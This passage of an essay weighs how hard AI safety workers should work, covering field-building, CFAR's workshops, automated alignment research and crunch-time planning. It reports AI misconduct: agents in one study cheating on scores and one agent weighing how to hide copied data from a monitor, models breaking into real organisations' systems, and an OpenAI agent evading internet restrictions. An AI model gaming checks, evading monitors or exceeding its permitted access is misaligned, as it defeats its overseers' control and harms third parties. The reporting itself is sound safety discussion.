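A more serious objection is that field-building may have made AI more dangerous. A commenter under Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. If those companies count as results of field-building, the commenter wrote, it has probably done much more harm than good so far, though it wasn't clear that they should.

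Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits the same way. The same efforts created a community with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to it when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

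Bergal gave a similar answer. She thinks that without field-building, powerful AI would have arrived only a little later, and the world would have been less aware of the danger and less prepared. She also expects recruiters to speed up AI much less in future, because so many other people and so much money now go into AI development.

Habryka is right that benefits and harms should be counted equally broadly, but which is larger depends on how much later the companies would have appeared and what people would have done with the extra time. Nobody in the discussion estimated either. Bergal's point about the future is easier to defend, because one more engineer could matter a good deal to a field of one or two thousand people but makes little difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

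Another commenter found a similar argument in a post by Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, and illustrated it with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, a programme that sends 500 people to each side raises the capabilities workforce by 5 per cent and the safety workforce by 50 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a 5 per cent larger capabilities workforce does, which these numbers don't measure. Someone who thinks safety research needs many more years might reject it.

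A commenter from MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which is much better than an even split. He guessed that a programme would break even with only one safety researcher for every hundred capabilities researchers, though he thought one for every ten was also a reasonable view. He has a stake in the answer, but even if his guess is badly wrong, the programme is well above break-even.

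The labels are less reliable than the margin suggests. Three early alumni told MATS that they worked on capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also did alignment work. The third worked at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety. Conversely, someone on a company's safety team may help it sell a better product, as the researchers who developed learning from human preferences did.

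Habryka therefore prefers to judge field-building by incentives, and he thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough guide, he distrusts programmes that mostly move people into positions where they benefit from building more powerful AI or from gaining power themselves. He favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. MATS is hard to classify by this test, because its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as at independent groups.

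### Working hard when the work might do harm

If a person can't tell whether her work helps, she may have a reason to slow down even if she never burns out. Elias Schmied set out the argument in June 2026 in *A simple argument for trying less hard*:

1. People who work on AI risk are very unsure whether their work does good or harm.
2. They therefore need to watch their own reasoning closely, so that they don't do more harm than good.
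3. Trying hard distorts that reasoning and leaves them less slack to question what they are doing.
4. Other things being equal, they should try less hard.

To support the first premise, Schmied lists ways safety work might backfire. A badly designed law could make things worse, and activists could turn one side of politics against their cause. Safety research that achieves little could give people false confidence. Strict control of AI systems could make them hostile, or could be wrong in itself if they turn out to matter morally. Schmied doubts several of these worries and admits he hasn't argued for them properly. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, as saying the odds of his own actions doing good are probably worse than 51 to 49. Karnofsky still chooses to work on AI safety and thinks it has a large impact.

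Schmied offers less support for the third premise. He says it is well known in psychology that people bend evidence to suit their goals, but he cites no study of how much worse this gets when they work harder. He also speculates, drawing on *active inference*, a theory in which the brain treats both beliefs and desires as predictions about the world. If wanting something changes what a person perceives, she may not be able to correct for it just by trying to be objective. But people can usually distinguish what they want from what they think is true, so the effect would have to be subtle.

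Salamon feared that people who understood the situation poorly would wear themselves out on work that achieves nothing, whereas Schmied thinks the work may achieve the opposite of what they intend. His reason for slowing down would therefore apply even to someone who could work 60 hours a week for decades without tiring.

A small calculation shows when his argument succeeds. Suppose the engineer's project has a 51 per cent chance of doing good, worth 1, and a 49 per cent chance of doing equal harm, worth −1. If she never checks, its expected value is 0.02. If she works steadily and notices half of harmful projects in time to drop them, the expected value rises to 0.51 − 0.245, or about 0.27, which is far more than she could gain by working extra hours without checking.

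On the lower estimate from the munitions data, a 60-hour week produces about 1.45 times as much as a 35-hour week. The table shows how good her judgement has to remain for the longer hours to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the project does good | Expected value at a steady pace | Long hours are better if she still notices |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.27 | more than 33% of harmful projects |
| 60% | 0.40 | more than 19% |
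| 75% | 0.63 | any share, even none |

So the argument is strong for someone who accepts Karnofsky's odds, if long hours badly damage her judgement, but it fails for someone with good reason to think three quarters of such projects help. Nobody has measured how much long hours damage judgement, and Schmied says he doesn't know how much people should change their behaviour.

The same figures can test one commenter's reply that only the group's judgement matters. In the example with nearly even odds, if colleagues independently catch half of the harmful projects she misses, long hours are better even when she notices almost nothing herself. But if her colleagues also work long hours, their judgement may suffer too, and the steady pace is better once each person's chance of noticing harm falls below about 30 per cent. The reply holds only if enough people with a say in the decision aren't pushing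 hard for the same goal. A group that keeps its research secret, as MIRI did, can't count on outsiders to provide that independent judgement.

The same commenter argued that doing less isn't neutral. If people are responsible for harm they could have prevented as well as for harm they cause, they can't escape the uncertainty by doing nothing. In the calculation, a dropped project is worth zero, but its value could be negative if the risk it addressed then goes unreduced. Schmied agreed that people shouldn't do nothing and called the distortion one consideration among many. The commenter's argument defeats the idea that someone in doubt should simply do less, but she still has a reason to check her work more often, which usually means spending fewer hours on the work itself.

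### Teaching people to think without recruiting them

Salamon has described something like Schmied's third premise in her own organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Between 2012 and 2020, most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. In a series of updates from December 2025, CFAR (2025) explained what its staff had since changed their minds about. In the main post, Salamon wrote that many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week and that many instructors had gone through very hard times.

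She had been frightened about AI all the time, and this affected which workshop guests interested her. She looked mostly for people who might do good safety research, give money or spread CFAR's ideas. Others had practical skills or ways of doing research that might have broadened her thinking, but she was "too tired to really see or care". She gave this account after changing her mind, but it is still striking because CFAR existed to teach people to think clearly.

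The new CFAR no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety or to bring about a particular outcome for AI. Its instructors are all very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier, and that it lets them ask whether CFAR should change course or close, since most of them don't depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose. She wants nobody to make large sacrifices for a distant benefit they can't check, and she wants staff to find their lives better, or at least no worse, in the short run too. If CFAR can't keep to this principle, she plans to shut it down.

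CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022 in November 2025, according to its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*. A second followed in January, and CFAR announced another for the end of September 2026. Each lasts four and a half days, and the first two were planned for about 25 guests. Roughly two thirds of the material is old. Guests learn to make trigger-action plans, deciding in advance what to do when a particular thing happens. They also practise "goal factoring", which means listing the aims behind a habit and looking for better ways to meet them. The new material covers subjects such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for hard or uncertain work. In one exercise, guests take turns spending ten minutes on a problem of their own while a partner helps as directed.

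These skills are close to what Salamon recommended in 2022, but there is little evidence yet that the workshops give people lasting general capacity. CFAR reports that guests rated the paired exercise above every other activity in November, that instructors felt more relaxed, and that many people had made friends at workshops over the years. It acknowledges that most of its material hasn't been verified by randomised controlled trials, and in September 2025 it asked readers what data it should collect to track how guests were doing. Salamon also worried that guests try out new mental habits without enough practical tasks to show whether the habits work. She contrasted this with the Burning Man festival, where people who experiment with their identities also have to repair complicated electronics in the desert.

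Some former staff think the workshops could do harm. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019 and was its curriculum director, wrote under the September update that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said that more than 95 per cent of past guests hadn't had a problem, but that some staff had pursued their own agendas at the expense of the rest, and he doubted that this would improve. He gave few details, and one reader objected that the warning was too general to assess or answer. Salamon acknowledged in December that she and others had too often tried to do something "to" their guests. As far as she could tell, the November workshop had avoided this. The dispute matters for her wider argument because trust is one of the capacities she wants people to build, and a workshop that misused trust would reduce it.

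CFAR is also tiny compared with the recruiting programmes. It listed gifts of $150,000 and $166,000 in 2025, while Bergal's team gave away more than 400 times as much. CFAR later fell short of its fundraising goal. Salamon could probably raise more by promising to help with AI risk again, but she has said she would rather close CFAR.

CFAR could in principle test its workshops fairly by randomly choosing which applicants attend now and which wait a year, then comparing the two groups before the second one attends. To have a good chance of detecting a modest benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 175 people in each group. Teaching the first group would take seven workshops, which at CFAR's recent pace means more than two years, and another 175 applicants would have to be willing to wait. CFAR would also have to decide what to measure. For example, friends and colleagues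 could report whether a participant had finished a project, or had dropped one after finding out that it wasn't working.

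## 2026: AI systems that do research, and what human capacity is then worth

In her 2022 reply to Buck Shlegeris, Anna Salamon conceded that obsessive 60-hour weeks could make sense if AI or a great many new people were going to take over the work within a year or two. She didn't expect that, and neither had happened by July 2024. Two years later, AI systems were doing some alignment research with little human help. If this is the kind of help Salamon had in mind, the engineer's work may soon be worth very little, which is a reason for her to work long hours now. Whether the engineer should do so depends on which parts of research the systems can do.

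### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, posted in April 2026, opened with the question of how alignment research can keep up with models that help build their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave an encouraging answer in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and chose ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure: flattering users, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, leaking private information, gaming a measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

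For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried to train the fault out of a small open model by repeating this cycle:

1. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
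4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for the other agents.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents.

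On all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the methods lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed these drops because it could only detect ones larger than about 11 to 13 points.

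Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to compete with the agents. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas on seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the people.

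The contest favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person working eight hours at $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips used for training.

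In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training in good behaviour. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This trial is closer to what the field would need, because people hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

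### Research without one

The same model did badly when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and a supply of chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

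They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and run hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's other contributors, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on that question, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

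The agents could have known that something was wrong, because their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the fatal faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Salamon had expected people who worked 60-hour weeks to be worse at backtracking, but these agents couldn't backtrack even though they didn't get tired.

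Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave much the same result, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, which may do better. They don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much consists of improving a known score.

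OpenAI's September 2026 claim fits both sets of results. In *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system is useful, but people still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

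The effect on the overall pace of research is less clear. Anthropic's own analysis found no sustained doubling, while METR's rough estimate in November was about double.

### What an hour of human work is worth

Some people conclude that human research will soon lose most of its value. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outperform top experts by about 2028, and half of the coming year's newcomers never to catch up with it. This reader would already put less effort into attracting beginners. If someone needs two years to become a good researcher and AI passes that standard in 18 months, the training is wasted, at least as preparation for research.

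One person replied that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation and building tools that help countries or companies cooperate. The first reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communication, but pointed out that established researchers have little reason to mentor a newcomer who can't contribute to their work. This reader also thought that newcomers who know too little about AI safety might not be needed even to manage AI agents, because another agent could do it.

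Both could be right about different tasks. Suppose a project takes the engineer 100 hours, 80 of them running experiments and 20 deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents run the experiments and she can check their work in ten hours, the project takes her 30 hours, so she can finish more than three times as many. Her skill at running experiments is then worth little, but each hour of good judgement achieves more than before. She saves no time if checking takes 80 hours, and finishing more projects is of little use if she chooses the wrong questions.

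The labour discount rate, which determined when long hours were worthwhile in the earlier calculations, therefore shouldn't be the same for everything the engineer does. It may be very steep for work that agents already do well. She has good reason to hurry if she is doing that work, but agents may do it more cheaply before she finishes. For choosing questions and checking answers, the rate could even be negative for a while, meaning that an hour next year is worth more than an hour today. If she will be needed for that work, she has much less reason to exhaust herself.

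Some evidence counts against putting much weight on human judgement. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a human researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and found no clear difference. Once someone has chosen a fault and a way to measure it, an experienced person's opinion about where to start may add nothing. But people had chosen the ten faults and checked the benchmarks by hand, and the agents needed good benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had the agents improve results on a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise.

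Benchmarks can also miss the most important faults. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a later assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a similar flaw, in which the model can't solve the task without going outside the permitted targets. Automated researchers may be able to train models to pass that test, but it exists because people investigated something they hadn't expected.

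Agents may also all try similar approaches. In the study of ten faults, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery took the same basic approach, which came from a well-known earlier paper. Forcing agents to propose something more original produced a method that did much better on power seeking in a broader test, but one that did worse on flattery. If alignment needs an idea that nobody has had yet, thousands of agents following the existing literature might not find it. People who use agents for everything could drift towards the questions agents handle well, because progress on those is quick.

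It is harder to say how the engineer should acquire good judgement, because people have usually acquired it by doing the routine work themselves. Toby Ord told Wiblin that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses the understanding she would have gained from doing it. He also thinks many scientific breakthroughs depend on what the mind does during sleep and breaks, which AI can't speed up. If he is right, a newcomer should do some experiments by hand even though an agent would be faster, and someone who fills every free hour with supervising agents may learn little. He didn't cite a study that measured this loss, so it is unclear how much of the routine work a person needs to do.

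Other abilities on Salamon's list don't depend on being better than AI at research. If an agent reports that a model is safe, someone has to decide whether to believe the report, and others have to decide whether to trust that person. A record of honesty helps them decide. A company can't buy such a record at $4 an hour, because it takes years to build.

### Saving resources for crunch time

Ajeya Cotra has a different reason for holding resources back. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when she was an adviser at Coefficient Giving (she has since moved to METR), she used "crunch time" for the period after AI has taken over most AI research but before it becomes too powerful to control. (Crunching in Cook and Corlouer's sense can happen at any time.) She thought this period might last only about 12 months by default.

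Her plan is to use as much AI labour as possible during that time to protect people from the next generation of AI. The systems would work on alignment, find and repair weaknesses in computer networks, prepare defences against new diseases and help governments negotiate. More than 80 per cent of her employer's grant money went on salaries at the time, but she thought that within a few years most of it might go on AI usage.

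Funders can prepare for this in ways that the engineer can't. Cotra suggested that they own chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that their wealth rises if computing becomes expensive when they need it. She also thought they would need a faster way to make decisions. At Coefficient Giving, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and up to four layers of staff then considered it, a process poorly suited to urgent decisions about spending a billion dollars.

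The plan depends on a reliable warning, as one version of Cook and Corlouer's capacity model does. Cotra said the plan would fail if AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, or if it became very good at improving AI while remaining bad at everything else. Outsiders might also be unable to buy the best systems if the leading company kept them for itself or needed all its computing power.

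She thought the most likely failure was a simpler one, in which a company has the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers but assigns only 100 of them to safety because it is afraid of falling behind. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, companies say they will redirect resources to safety, but none has committed to a figure. A funder's savings can't make up for that, however well invested. So people who can get companies to promise a specific share of their AI labour to safety, and check that they keep the promise, may do more for the plan than people who save money for it.

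The plan also relies on AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Cotra thinks an AI that wanted power would have a motive to sabotage work on disease as well as work on alignment. People lose much of the speed if they check everything it produces, but they may hand over control if they check too little. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but one agent considered how to describe its training data so the monitor wouldn't notice that the data copied a test's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

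For the engineer, holding resources back mostly means reaching crunch time in good health. Suppose crunch time starts in a year and lasts for a year. If she works 60 hours a week until then instead of 35, she produces about 1.45 times as much, on the lower estimate from the munitions data. With the burnout hazard of 0.3 used earlier, she also has about a 26% chance of being unable to work when crunch time starts. She therefore gains 0.45 of a year's work now and loses, on average, 0.26 of a year's work during crunch time. The longer hours are worthwhile only if a year of her work during crunch time is worth less than about 1.7 times a year of her work now.

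That may well be true if she runs experiments, because AI agents will probably be running most of them by then. But if she is one of the few people who can tell a sound result from one that is only persuasive, her work in the second year could be worth many times as much, so she should protect her health. Even someone certain that crunch time is a year away may therefore have good reason not to sprint.

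Cotra wanted people to act before crunch time. She suggested that some specialise now in whatever AI is likely to do worst at that point. Her example was stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time to organise and which even a brilliant system in a data centre can't do by itself. She also wanted funders to keep testing how much of their grantees' work AI can do, and to increase their spending on AI gradually. A funder whose first large AI research project costs a billion dollars will probably make expensive mistakes.

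### Winning more time

*What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* by Salamon lists time as one resource, and in 2026 AI companies briefly provided a little more of it by pausing some training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then stopped all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

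In the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for external evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He wanted these measures to gain a year or two.

In the earlier illustration, where an hour on the engineer's project is worth 0.1, that much time could change her best choice.

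| Time until AI arrives | Chance of recognising the path in time | Value of an hour of capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 years and 2 weeks | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 4 years | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 5 years | 0.49 | 0.15 |

One extra year is just enough to make general capacity the better choice, and two years make it clearly better. A two-week pause changes almost nothing. The table's results also depend on the deadline moving for everyone. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the field may gain no time. The pauses of August and September are better understood as time for the companies to repair their own safeguards.

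Longer delays would affect how long people must sustain their effort, as well as the engineer's choice of project. In July, Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about "Plan A", his group's proposal for roughly a decade of slower, more open development in which people could solve alignment. Cotra also said that if there were a clear sign of runaway progress, she would want to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. She preferred a slow advance to a complete stop followed by a sudden restart. People can't work at full intensity for ten years, so anyone working for an agreement to slow down should hope that the field will still have people able to make use of the extra time.

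Ord would go further and have governments ban superintelligence until someone makes a compelling case for lifting the ban. He told Wiblin that he preferred this to a pause because people expect a pause to end by itself. He accepted that a ban could backfire if companies kept collecting chips and waited just below the limit, ready to race when it was lifted. But a ban might also become easier to maintain as people got used to it. Any such agreement needs negotiators, inspectors and engineers who can verify what a data centre is doing, and few will come from a field that trains almost everyone to run experiments on language models.

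Skilled people can sometimes move quickly to where they are needed. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where much of what a good software engineer knows is still useful. Salamon hoped for this kind of flexibility, but her case is harder. Engineers have worked on security and reliability for decades and understand both fairly well, whereas someone reassigned to alignment might not know where to begin. Anthropic also had managers who could direct the move. Nobody can do that for the wider field, so its members have to notice for themselves that the work has changed, and they need enough free time and savings to change with it.
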